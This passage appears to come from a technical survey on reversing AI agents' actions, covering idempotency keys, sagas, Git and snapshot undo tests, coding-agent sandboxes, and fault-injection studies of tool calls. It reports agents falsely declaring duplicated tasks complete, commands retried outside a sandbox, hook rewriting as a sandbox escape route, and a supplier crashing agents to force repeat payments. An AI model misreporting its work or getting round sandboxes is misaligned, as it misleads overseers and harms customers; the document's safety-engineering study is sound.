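A rollback can spread from agent to agent only as long as everything it reaches can roll back. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. So before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever crashes later. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. In the shop, the refund agent must record each refund before it sends the request. Otherwise it might crash, restart from a state from before the refund, and pay again. Recording a refund doesn't ensure that it was correct.

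Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to go further and reverse events that people had already seen. They built an undo system for the staff who run an email server. If a badly configured spam filter destroys good mail for a day, the operator can rewind the whole server to its state before the mistake, fix the filter, and replay everything that users and outside senders did in the meantime. The system logs what people intended, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting data, so the repaired server can carry out the same requests correctly.

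After the replay, some users will find that messages they had read are missing or different. The software compares what each user saw the first time with what the replay produced. It ignores differences if nobody had seen the original. For most other differences, it puts an apology and an explanation of the change in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message whose text has since changed, the software may cancel the deletion and let the user decide.

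People outside the server needed a different solution. When the server rejects a message, it immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying, but it typically delays the final failure notice for four hours so that the operator can correct a mistake and deliver the mail. Once the final notice has gone out, the system will not deliver the message even if it could, because the sender may already have reacted, for example by telephoning. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend email that had left for the internet.

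Their measurements also show that U, the time to undo, can grow with D, the time to detect, because the system has to repeat everything that happened before anyone noticed the mistake. With 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took just under ten minutes. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at the daily peak, so replaying half an hour of peak traffic would take another 23 minutes, and replaying three hours would take about two hours and twenty minutes.

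### Timeouts and idempotency keys

To undo an action, an agent first has to know whether it happened. Suppose the refund agent sends a request to the payment company and gets no answer within thirty seconds. The shop can't tell from this whether the request never arrived, the refund went through but the reply got lost, or the request is still waiting in a queue.

| What happened to the request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key | No retry |
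|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One refund | One refund | No refund |
| The refund went through, but the reply got lost | Two refunds | One refund | One refund |
| It is still waiting and will go through later | Two refunds | One refund | One refund |

Asking the company whether the refund exists doesn't always show whether it is safe to try again. If the request is still in the queue, the company can correctly answer no and then issue the refund a minute later. Zhu and colleagues add that some services take a while to show changes they have already made. A "no" justifies another attempt only if the company also guarantees that no earlier request can still take effect.

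With an idempotency key, the agent can retry without knowing which of the three things happened, because the company records each key it accepts and doesn't issue another refund when the key is repeated. But the key has to identify the intended refund rather than the attempt. If an agent restarts and generates a new key, the company treats the request as a new refund. Keys also expire, and after that a retry can pay twice. The response to a repeated request may also describe the original result, even if someone has reversed the refund since.

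Idempotency keys prevent duplicates but don't correct mistakes. If an agent sends a refund request for the wrong amount five times with the same key, the customer receives only one refund, but the amount is still wrong.

### Two irreversible actions in separate services

Databases use two-phase commit to coordinate a transaction across several systems. A coordinator first checks whether each participant is ready to commit. Once a participant confirms that it is ready, which Gray compares to saying "I do" at a wedding, it can no longer abort on its own. The coordinator tells the participants to commit if all of them confirm, and otherwise they all abort.

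The method needs services that can prepare an action and then wait to be told whether to complete it. Many outside services can only perform the action. Suppose a pipeline must make an irreversible payment through one company and send an email through another, and neither offers a way to prepare. Whichever the pipeline does first, the other may fail. Sending both requests at the same moment doesn't help, because each company can still accept or refuse regardless of the other. If only one action succeeds, the job is left half done, because the pipeline can't undo that action.

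A gate in front of both actions can ensure that the amounts are right and approved, but it can't make the second company accept after the first has. Zhu and colleagues write that "a local transaction cannot make an uncooperative remote service atomic", where atomic means all-or-nothing. They note that even Atomix, which holds back irreversible effects, must handle cases where only some of them took place.

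A pipeline can still make the half-finished state less likely or less harmful. If one of the services offers a reservation, the pipeline can reserve there first, carry out the other action, and then confirm. If the second action can fail only temporarily, the pipeline can retry it with an idempotency key until it succeeds. If neither is possible, it can start with the action that does less harm on its own. For example, it can issue a refund before emailing the customer about it, because a refund without an email may be puzzling but does less harm than promising a refund that never arrives.

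### The shop's refund step fails

These rules give quite different results depending on how the shop arranges the last two steps, the refunds and the emails. Suppose 300 customers each overpaid by €21 (all numbers here are invented). This time the shop has kept a copy of the old price records, so the refund amounts are right. The agents have edited the code, tested it, deleted the wrong prices and deployed the fix. They then refund one customer at a time and email each one immediately afterwards. The first 120 refunds go through, but the 121st request times out.

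Under a plain saga, the coordinating program treats the timeout as a failure and starts to compensate from the latest step backwards.

| Step, latest first | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 121, outcome unknown | A new charge, or nothing | One customer may lose another €21, or may keep a refund that the shop can't account for |
| 120 emails | 120 corrections | 120 customers have two contradictory emails |
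| 120 refunds, €2,520 in all | 120 new charges | Some cards fail and some customers object |
| Deployment | The earlier release | The pricing bug is live again |
| Deletion of wrong prices | The saved rows | The wrong prices are back |
| Test in staging | A fresh copy | No lasting effect |
| Code edit | The earlier version in Git | The bug is back in the repository |

The compensations for emails and refunds alternate, because the saga undoes its steps in reverse order. Even if every compensation succeeds, the shop is worse off than if it had done nothing after the timeout, because it has taken back 120 correct refunds and started overcharging people again. Returning to the starting point makes sense for a cancelled holiday but not for a repair, which starts from a fault. The shop would do better with a save point, a state partway through the task that recovery doesn't go back past. If it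 sets one after the deployment, a failed refund can no longer undo the deployment and bring back the bug.

Now suppose the refund agent first writes all 300 amounts into a table, and a separate program compares them with the saved price records. Each refund gets an idempotency key made from the order number and the reason for the refund. The emails stay in a queue until the payment company's records show all 300 refunds.

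When request 121 times out, the agent sends it again with the same key, so the company pays only once whether or not the first attempt went through. If the payment service is down for the afternoon, the other 179 refunds and the emails wait, and nobody has to write a correction. When the service returns, the agent finishes the list and the emails go out. If an email bounces, that customer still has the money.

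The gate on the emails does not stop wrong refunds. If the table had contained wrong amounts, 120 customers would have received them before the timeout, and they could have seen the money on their bank statements without any email. The comparison with the old prices protects the shop because it catches mistakes while the refunds are still rows in a table that the shop can change. In Gray's terms, everything done up to that point is a protected action.

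### How agent researchers use these ideas

Research on language-model agents took up undo early. In *GoEX* (2024), Shishir Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an agent's action after seeing its result than to approve it beforehand. Their design therefore let a person reverse an action, and tried to limit the damage when it couldn't be reversed. Reviewing the result afterwards works well for a file or a draft, but less well for an email, because the recipient sees it at about the same time as the person checking it.

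*Revisable by Design*, the 2026 paper that separates an agent's context from its changes to the world, applies sagas to agents whose user changes the request halfway through. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. Both results follow directly from the definitions of the classes, so they are only as reliable as the label on each tool. For example, a hotel booking labelled compensable may turn out to be irreversible if the hotel refuses to cancel it.

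Their claim about the reversibility ratio, ρ, is weaker. They state that a run of n steps will on average contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. For a ratio of 0.9 and 1,000 steps, that is at least 100 actions. But the ratio ignores how often an agent calls each tool, so the actual number can be lower. An agent that spends all 1,000 steps reading files takes no such actions.

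Zhai and colleagues also propose that the agent return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, keeping all earlier work. They compared several methods, including this one, in 1,008 runs of planning, travel and publishing tasks, with simulated tools and another language model as the judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, this rule scored 3.07 and a complete restart scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the restart. Agents that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for starting with a different request.

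The test made compensation easier because it involved no real airline that could refuse a cancellation. The model also has only one agent and one user, so Zhai and colleagues can say that an agent's context is always reversible because no second agent has read its messages. Their published algorithm undoes actions from the earliest to the latest, the opposite of a saga. This order could cause trouble whenever a later action depends on an earlier one.

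*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four guarantees of the classic database model, known as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Its data analysis agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If validation succeeds, the agent saves the changes to its workspace as a new version, leaving earlier versions intact. If validation fails, the agent discards the attempt, keeps it out of its memory and tries again. This prevents much of the cascading described above, because later steps never see a rejected result. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over leading agents on standard benchmarks, but this measures how well the agent did its tasks, not how well it recovered from outside effects.

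Under their definition, rollback or compensation leaves "no invalid side effects", which compensation cannot guarantee. The decision to commit is also less certain than in a database. The agent looks for execution errors, asks a language model to review the work, and compares the model's confidence with and without the supporting evidence. A mistake that runs without errors and looks plausible to the model can pass all three checks. Validation comes after execution, so if a tool sends email, the message leaves before the agent decides whether to commit, unless the developers hold it back, as Gray recommended in 1981.

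## Tests of version control, snapshots, sandboxes and staging environments

The early steps of the shop's repair change things the shop controls, such as code files, a copied database and the programs that run its tests. Developers can use several tools to return these to an earlier state. How well each tool works depends on what it records and on whether anyone has changed the same things since.

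### What Git records

A Git commit records all tracked files at one moment, with a message, an author and a link to the previous commit. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a chain of these commits. When the shop's agent commits its pricing fix, Git adds a commit and moves the branch name to it. A reset undoes this by moving the name back to an earlier commit, while a revert adds a new commit that reverses the old one's changes. Reverting is safer on a branch that several people use, because nobody's commits drop out of the chain.

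Git merges two branches with a three-way merge, which compares the newest version on each branch with the last commit they share. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines, the merge stops until someone chooses between the two versions.

Git tracks only the files that someone has told it to track. Teams usually leave out password files and files that a program can regenerate. The repository also doesn't contain the live database, installed software or running programs. If an agent deletes an untracked file, Git has no copy to restore.

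Waghmare and Sufi tested undo in Git and SQLite through tools that agents use, in 16 scenarios, each with two small text samples. They reversed Git commits with a soft reset, which moves the branch back but leaves the files alone. When a merge was still in progress, the branch, the files and the list of changes chosen for the next commit returned to their earlier state. But in both cases the reset lost the markers that record an unfinished merge, so the next commit would look like ordinary work on one branch instead of a merge of two.

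The result was worse when a colleague had committed something after the agent. The reset removed the newest commit from the branch, whoever had made it, so it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, again in 2 of 2 cases. The colleague's file survived on disk. A simple guard avoided this by resetting the branch only if the agent's commit was still the newest.

Git also lets people select one version of a file for the next commit and then keep editing the file. After the agent's tool cleared such a selection, adding the file again selected the later version, so the earlier selection was lost.

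### Undoing a mistake after a colleague's edit

Plain files have the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and sometimes a colleague then edited it too. They compared three ways to undo the agent's edit. They could restore the whole saved file, restore it only if nobody had edited the file after the agent, or use a three-way merge to remove only the agent's edit. They ran every combination on four small test files with different characters and line endings, and each combination gave the same result on all four.

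| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

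In a further scenario no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit in every case.

The database tests followed the same pattern. When an agent created a table in SQLite and then dropped it, the database usually returned to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table. If someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row. A guard that checked for later rows prevented this loss by blocking the drop.

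Changing a value back was easier. The test program saved the old value before the agent's update and later restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked even when someone had since changed another row. If someone had changed the same row, the restore command matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

Restoring a database to its starting state and keeping later legitimate work are different goals, and testing only one can mislead. Dropping the table matched the original database in 2 of 2 cases, although it destroyed somebody's row. When another row had changed, the selective update matched the original in 0 of 2 cases because it correctly kept that change. Scoring recovery only by comparison with the starting state would therefore favor the method that lost data.

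Even a clean merge can leave a file wrong if later work relied on the mistake. Suppose an agent accidentally changes the delivery charge on the shop's help page from €5 to €4, and a colleague adds in the next paragraph that two parcels cost €8. A three-way merge restores the €5 but keeps the €8, so the two paragraphs contradict each other. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work comes to rely on it.

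Some work has no saved version. An agent that operates a browser might close a tab containing someone's half-written reply to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi tried to recover the final text from five kinds of text field in Chromium, Firefox and Safari after the tab had closed.

| Where the draft was | Address opened again, all three browsers | Closed tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab restored, Safari |
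|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, never saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Storage that lasts for one browser session | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Local storage, saved at every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Local storage, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, never saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile brought back only what was in local storage, and a fresh profile brought back nothing. Whether a closed tab can be restored therefore depends on the page and the browser. The browsers ran under different conditions, some without a visible window, which may explain some of the differences between them.

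None of these figures is a failure rate, because Waghmare and Sufi wrote the samples and chose the scenarios to probe particular claims. "4 of 4" means that restoring a whole file erased a colleague's edit whenever there was one, but how often colleagues edit the same file is unknown. The later edits always came after the agent had finished and before the undo began, so the tests don't cover simultaneous edits. They also leave out crashes, lost permissions and outsiders who have already seen the change. The failures are more informative than the successes, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a soft reset always undoes a commit, while four successful merges of short text files are weak evidence about merging a large program.

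### Snapshots of files and running programs

A snapshot saves everything in its scope, including files that Git doesn't track. Most modern snapshots use copy-on-write storage. Taking one copies nothing at first, because the snapshot and the working version share the same blocks. When a program changes a block, the system writes the new contents elsewhere and keeps the old block for the snapshot. If an agent changes one 4-kilobyte block on a 10-gigabyte disk, the snapshot needs only about 4 kilobytes of extra space.

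A running program also has state that isn't in any file, such as values in memory and its place in the task. A process checkpoint saves this state. The operating system can write the program's memory to disk, which is slow, or duplicate the running program. The duplicate shares memory with the original until one of them changes it, much as copy-on-write files share blocks.

A rollback has to return files and memory to the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, note that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the repository with Git but don't save the running process. A program still running after the reset may hold in memory the contents of files that are no longer on the disk. If the memory is restored but the files aren't, the program resumes with files that have changed since that memory was saved.

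DeltaBox saves the file system and the agent's process together after the agent finishes an action. It freezes the layer of the file system that holds recent changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. At the same time, it duplicates the process and keeps the duplicate frozen. To go back, it discards the current process, switches to the saved layers and starts a new copy of the frozen process. The method is fast because each step changes little data. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

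DeltaBox was tested on recorded attempts to fix software bugs, in which the agent tried several approaches and often went back to an earlier point. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, which didn't delay the agent because it was already waiting for the language model. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen process was no longer in memory. E2B and CubeSandbox, two systems that save whole virtual machines, took about 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore. Copying the files back and repeating all the agent's earlier actions took 14 seconds. Saving and restoring took more than 40% of the running time on both virtual-machine systems, compared with 1 to 2% on DeltaBox.

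For mistakes inside such a sandbox, the time to undo, U, is practically zero, so containment depends almost entirely on how soon somebody notices them. But DeltaBox doesn't undo anything outside the sandbox, and inside it saves only the agent's process and the task's files. A restored agent continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, with no sign that it was rolled back. The shop's refund agent could therefore repeat a refund it had already sent, unless the request carried an idempotency key. For changes to remote systems, Dong and colleagues refer to the remedies of transaction theory: transactions on the remote system, delayed output and compensation.

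*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) applies version control to the agents' own state. The software adds commits, reverts and branches to LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. Each checkpoint contains the conversation, the record of tool calls, the settings and the intermediate reasoning. In the experiment, agents fetched summaries of research papers and then wrote a report in three more steps. The researchers compared two ways of prompting for those three steps.

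The saving comes from not repeating shared steps. With one way to search and two ways to do each of the three later steps, there are eight possible reports. Producing each from the beginning takes 4 × 8 = 32 steps, but going back to the last shared checkpoint takes only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. AgentGit ran fastest of the four systems compared. It used far less text than two of them and about as much as plain LangGraph, which can already go back but discards the later results when it does. The experiment shows that checkpoints save work, but its agents only read and wrote text, so it doesn't test whether checkpoints can recover from a harmful action.

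Undo in commercial coding agents covers less than it does in these research systems. Claude Code's rewind command uses file snapshots taken before each user prompt. Claude Code keeps the snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The command undoes edits made with Claude's own editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so it can't recover a file that an agent deletes with one. It also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, on the version for developers who build their own agents, adds that rewinding doesn't undo creating, moving or deleting folders. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

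### Branches of a database

Some databases now offer branches too. An agent can create a branch of the shop's data, delete the wrong prices there, run its checks and discard the branch if something looks wrong. The branch takes little extra storage because copy-on-write lets it share all unchanged data with the original. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents on the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did.

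In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tested such databases on five workloads, ranging from software development with five agents to a simulation with 1,000 branches. No system completed all five within the limit of two hours per workload. Neon read data at almost normal speed, but it was 25 times slower than its competitor Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt created and switched branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

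*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) concludes from this benchmark that today's branching databases don't support agents' workloads. That is fair for agents that explore hundreds or thousands of possibilities, but the shop needs only one or two branches, and Dolt completed the workloads for software development and data cleaning. Getting the result back into the live database is a more serious problem for the shop. Among the systems tested, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches, and Neon supported neither. Without a merge, the shop has to repeat the change on the live data.

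Branches can also help find the cause of an error. Suppose one of 1,000 recorded transactions corrupted the shop's order table. An agent can start from an earlier state known to be correct, replay the first 500 transactions on a branch and check the result. If the error is there, the agent tries the first 250; otherwise it tries the first 750. About ten branches are enough to identify the transaction, and customers don't notice the search.

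### What sandboxes limit

A sandbox limits what an agent can read or send, as well as what it can change. The limits on reading and sending matter more for irreversible actions, since restoring a snapshot cannot make a leaked password secret again. The makers of three widely used coding agents describe their limits as follows.

| Limit | Claude Code (sandbox off until the user turns it on) | Codex | Cursor |
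|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent's commands can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | Usually the project folder | The project folder and a temporary folder |
| Network | No domains until someone approves them | Off by default | Off by default |
| Secrets stored in files | Mostly readable unless the user lists them | Users can make chosen files unreadable | Readable unless the user lists them in an ignore file |

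Claude Code routes the traffic of sandboxed commands through a separate program, which checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed domains. By default, the program doesn't look inside encrypted requests, so it doesn't restrict what the agent does at an allowed domain. If the shop allows the payment company's domain, for example, the agent can issue a refund there as well as look one up.

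Hiding credentials from an agent leaves a similar gap, because it makes them hard to leak but doesn't prevent the agent from misusing them. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real password and insert the real one only in requests to approved destinations. In cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a program outside the sandbox keeps the user's token for GitHub, a site where companies store code. But an agent that holds a placeholder for the payment password can still use it to send wrong refunds.

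Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file editing tools and the servers that connect it to outside services run outside the sandbox, under permission rules or with the user's full access. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person approves the retry, another model reviews it, or the command runs without any prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code also runs commands without it by default. Companies can change both defaults. For unsupervised work, Anthropic advises putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

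OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a policy on when the agent must ask for approval. Users can let Codex ask whenever it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or choose the full-access setting, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. They can also stop the agent from reading chosen files while still letting it change the rest of the project. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, as described in *Running Codex safely*, it allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Cursor's code editor also has a sandbox, announced in *Agent Sandboxing*, and a model can ask the user for approval to work outside it.

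A sandboxed command can also cause harm later by changing a file that another program will run. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks whenever someone commits. If an agent could rewrite a hook from inside the sandbox, its code would run outside the sandbox the next time a programmer committed. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to hooks and to its own settings, and Cursor permanently protects its settings files. But no sandbox can block writes to the project's ordinary code if the agent's job is to edit it. When the shop deploys that code, any mistake in it takes effect outside the sandbox.

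Deleting a sandbox doesn't necessarily undo all of an agent's changes. Docker offers sandboxes that run in their own virtual machines, and removing one deletes everything the agent installed there. But if the user connected a project folder directly, the agent's changes to that folder remain on the user's computer, and the user needs Git or a backup to undo them.

### Why a staging copy differs from the live system

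A staging environment needs realistic data, so companies often build it from a copy of the live database. They may shrink the copy to save money and remove customers' personal details, and both changes can hide errors. A delete command that finishes in a second on 1,000 rows may block a table with ten million rows for minutes while customers wait. If the price bug affected only customers with foreign addresses, and the shop removed all addresses from the copy, the test would miss the bug.

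Copy-on-write can produce a full copy quickly, but making the copy may disturb the live system. According to Ang and colleagues, PostgreSQL 18's fast cloning method requires closing all other connections to the original database while it runs.

Even a perfect copy lacks the live system's users. In staging, no customer buys a mug between the moment an agent reads the stock and the moment it writes the new figure. BranchBench has the same limitation, because all its branches come from one starting state and no other users or tasks use the database. Ang and colleagues designed it this way to study branching on its own, so their results don't measure how well a change tested on a branch would work in a busy shop.

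The copy also becomes outdated while the agent works on it. Suppose the shop copies its database at ten o'clock and finishes testing the deletion at eleven. Replacing the live database with the tested copy would erase an hour of orders, so the shop has to repeat the deletion on the live data, some of which is new. It should save the exact command that passed the test and run that, since an agent asked to do the same job again may write a different one.

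Outside services are the hardest part to copy. The shop can connect staging to a test account at the payment company and to a mail server that delivers nothing. The test account may accept every refund, while some live refunds may fail because customers have closed their cards. The test mail server can show that the agent wrote 300 messages, but not whether the addresses are right.

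## Fault-injection experiments on agents' tool calls

In fault-injection experiments, researchers make a tool call fail on purpose, let the agent carry on, and then compare what the services recorded with what the task required. This shows what an agent does when a tool's response goes missing, which a test mail server that accepts every message can't show. The most troublesome faults are those in which the call succeeds but the agent doesn't find out.

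### Lost replies

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a test called LIMBO from six simulated services: billing, email, support tickets, a database, deployments and social media. The test software breaks a chosen call in one of twelve ways, and a hidden ledger records every charge, email and deployment that actually happened. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once.

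When a request went through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the service carried out the request but reported an internal error, the rates rose to 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones. Removing the instruction to act exactly once raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults where a lookup can show whether the action happened, mostly because the weaker models duplicated more often.

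The same kind of fault produced far worse results in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which ran each task once normally and once with a fault. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of the tasks in normal runs. When a reply was lost, it recovered in only 21% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and 66% of all runs with a fault left a duplicate. Yet the same model was one of the six in LIMBO that together left duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost reply.

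The likely explanation is that, in these UndoBench runs, the software around the model automatically repeated a failed call up to three times, so the duplicate could exist before the model had a chance to check. Li also found that when ordinary client software retried failed calls without telling the model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A company could therefore buy a better model and lose the benefit because its client software retries failed calls by default.

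Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in four workflows, counting only tasks they completed when no fault was injected.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
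| Look first, then repeat if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A fault before the change is harmless because there is nothing to duplicate. When the fault came halfway through the change, the agent succeeded only in one workflow, a cloud deployment whose unfinished state it could see and complete. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that the agent had no permitted way to remove, and Git stops with an error as long as that file exists. Git commits are usually the easiest thing in the pipeline to undo, but an interrupted command can still leave Git stuck.

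Idempotency keys look weak in this table because few of the services recognised them. Only three of the twelve workflows in the full set did. When the researchers made all twelve recognise the keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid answers from the model.

The main UndoBench study used two small Llama models, which completed 84% of the tasks normally and recovered from faults in 47% of those. The later runs with larger models are more relevant today, but like the main study, they used simulated services, injected only one fault per run, and covered only twelve different tasks.

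In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) held the task, fault and model constant and varied only the service's interface. Interfaces with explicit rules for effects, such as letting calls be repeated safely or rejecting writes if the data has changed, reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points across three model families. Adding a way to verify the final state reduced false reports of the outcome by 27.8 points, though the effect depended strongly on the model.

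### Requests that arrive late

Checking before resending works only if the request has already taken effect or never will. In another LIMBO fault, the agent sees a timeout while its request is still on the way, and the service carries it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The six strongest models usually checked, found nothing and sent the request again. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%. In a further fault, the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees only an ordinary success. This fault led to duplicates in 74% of episodes, because nothing prompts the agent to check.

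Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Take a service without idempotency keys and an agent that always finishes the job within time T if its first request never arrives. Let λ be the time before a completed action shows up in a lookup, and let δ be the delay before the original request takes effect. If

δ > T + λ,

the agent sees the same thing whether the request was lost or is merely late, right up to the moment it sends the second one. It has to send the second one if the first was lost. It will therefore also send it when the first is late, and the customer gets two refunds.

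An agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before looking. Li used four models to compare waiting against using keys. In one set of runs the delay was always 90 seconds, and in the other it varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Policy | Exactly once, fixed delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average time per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
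| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Every service accepts keys, the agent decides | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes without being told to. None of the 432 repeated requests that carried the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

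A lookup that returns outdated results can be worse than no lookup. Among the strongest models, about 30% of actions that agents could look up ended in duplicates, compared with 13% of actions that nobody could look up. Agents with a lookup trusted its outdated result, while those without one mostly asked a human operator, who in the simulation always knew the answer.

Li found a similar effect with a safeguard that checked for an earlier success before letting any repeated request through, and told the model so. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. This resembles the overcompensation that Sagan feared at nuclear sites.

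Agents seldom noticed the damage. In 90% of the episodes that left a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. These reports give the shop's staff no reason to look for an error, which lengthens D, the time until somebody detects it, in the inequality D + U < E.

### Restored checkpoints and crashed programs

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint creates the same uncertainty, because it removes a request from the agent's memory but not from the service's records. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised repeated requests by their reference number. They then restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent generated a new reference number, so the bank, as designed, treated the second request as a new payment. This happened in all 10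 restores and in none of the 10 runs without one. The bank's protection works only if the caller repeats its request exactly.

A dishonest supplier who runs one of the agent's tools could exploit this by crashing the agent after each payment, so that each restore produces another payment. Restoring a checkpoint can also revive an approval that the agent has already used. When the service checked only that the approval was genuine, the agent reused a single-use approval for a different action in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

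The test was small, with ten trials of one modest open model, Qwen3-32B, and a more careful agent might check the account before paying. But Zheng and colleagues also found reports of unwanted repeats or other side effects in 12 widely used agent programs, none of which guaranteed that a tool call takes effect only once. They propose recording every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare the new call with the record, return the old answer if the intent is the same, and block the call if the intent differs. They have not tested this, and the second model could also make mistakes. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a sandbox system called Crab already gives a restored agent saved answers so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

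Crashes also raise the question of whether anyone can establish afterwards what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied this by replaying 96 saved model responses through a program and interrupting it at chosen moments, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The full version of the program checks that an action is authorised, records it in a ledger before sending it, and attaches a key that the receiving service recognises. After a crash, it queries the service to find out what happened and updates the ledger, a step called reconciliation.

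In 200 comparable cases of crashes and repeated requests, the full version left no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions left them in 117. Xu then switched off only reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where a crash followed the effect, the outcome remained ambiguous because the service had acted while the ledger still listed the action as unfinished. In the shop, no customer would get a second refund, but the staff couldn't tell from their own records who had received the first. Keys therefore prevent duplicate refunds, but any step that depends on knowing who was refunded still has to wait.

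The full version of the protection ran at about one-seventh of the simplest version's speed and stored roughly 10 kilobytes more per action. On Linux, the full version completed 42 operations per second and the simplest one 319. On Windows, with data saved to a USB drive, the figures were 3 and 21. These differences would hardly matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each model response, but they might for a company with hundreds of agents on one server.

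The safeguards could also block work. The full version doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of it. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Xu's counts were the same on both platforms, but the trials reused the same 24 cases. The matching counts therefore show that one program behaves consistently, not that the results were independently confirmed. The service was a local database under Xu's control.

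Reconciliation only works if the service can give a reliable answer. When it can't, the agent has to wait, ask again, work on other parts of the task or call a person. Zhu and colleagues built software that lists every situation still compatible with what the agent has seen and rejects any action that would break a rule in even one of them. They tested language models with the evidence alone and with the evidence plus a planner's recommended next action. With the recommendation, the models completed 30 of 58 tasks in a way that could be certified from the evidence, compared with 9 of 58 without it, and proposed 272 actions instead of 399.

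The improvement may not be due to the planner itself. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each certified 28 of 37 tasks, so advice from a short list of fixed rules might have helped the models just as much. The researchers also gave the planner every possible sequence of delays and failures in advance, which a shop wouldn't have. Even so, nearly half the tasks with advice ended without certified completion, though some of these may have had no safe way to finish.

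### How Atomix decides when an effect is final

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, is designed to prevent problems earlier by controlling when effects become final. Suppose one of the shop's agents cancels an order while another changes the order's delivery address. Atomix puts each agent's calls in a transaction and gives the transactions increasing numbers, here 7 for the cancellation and 8 for the address change.

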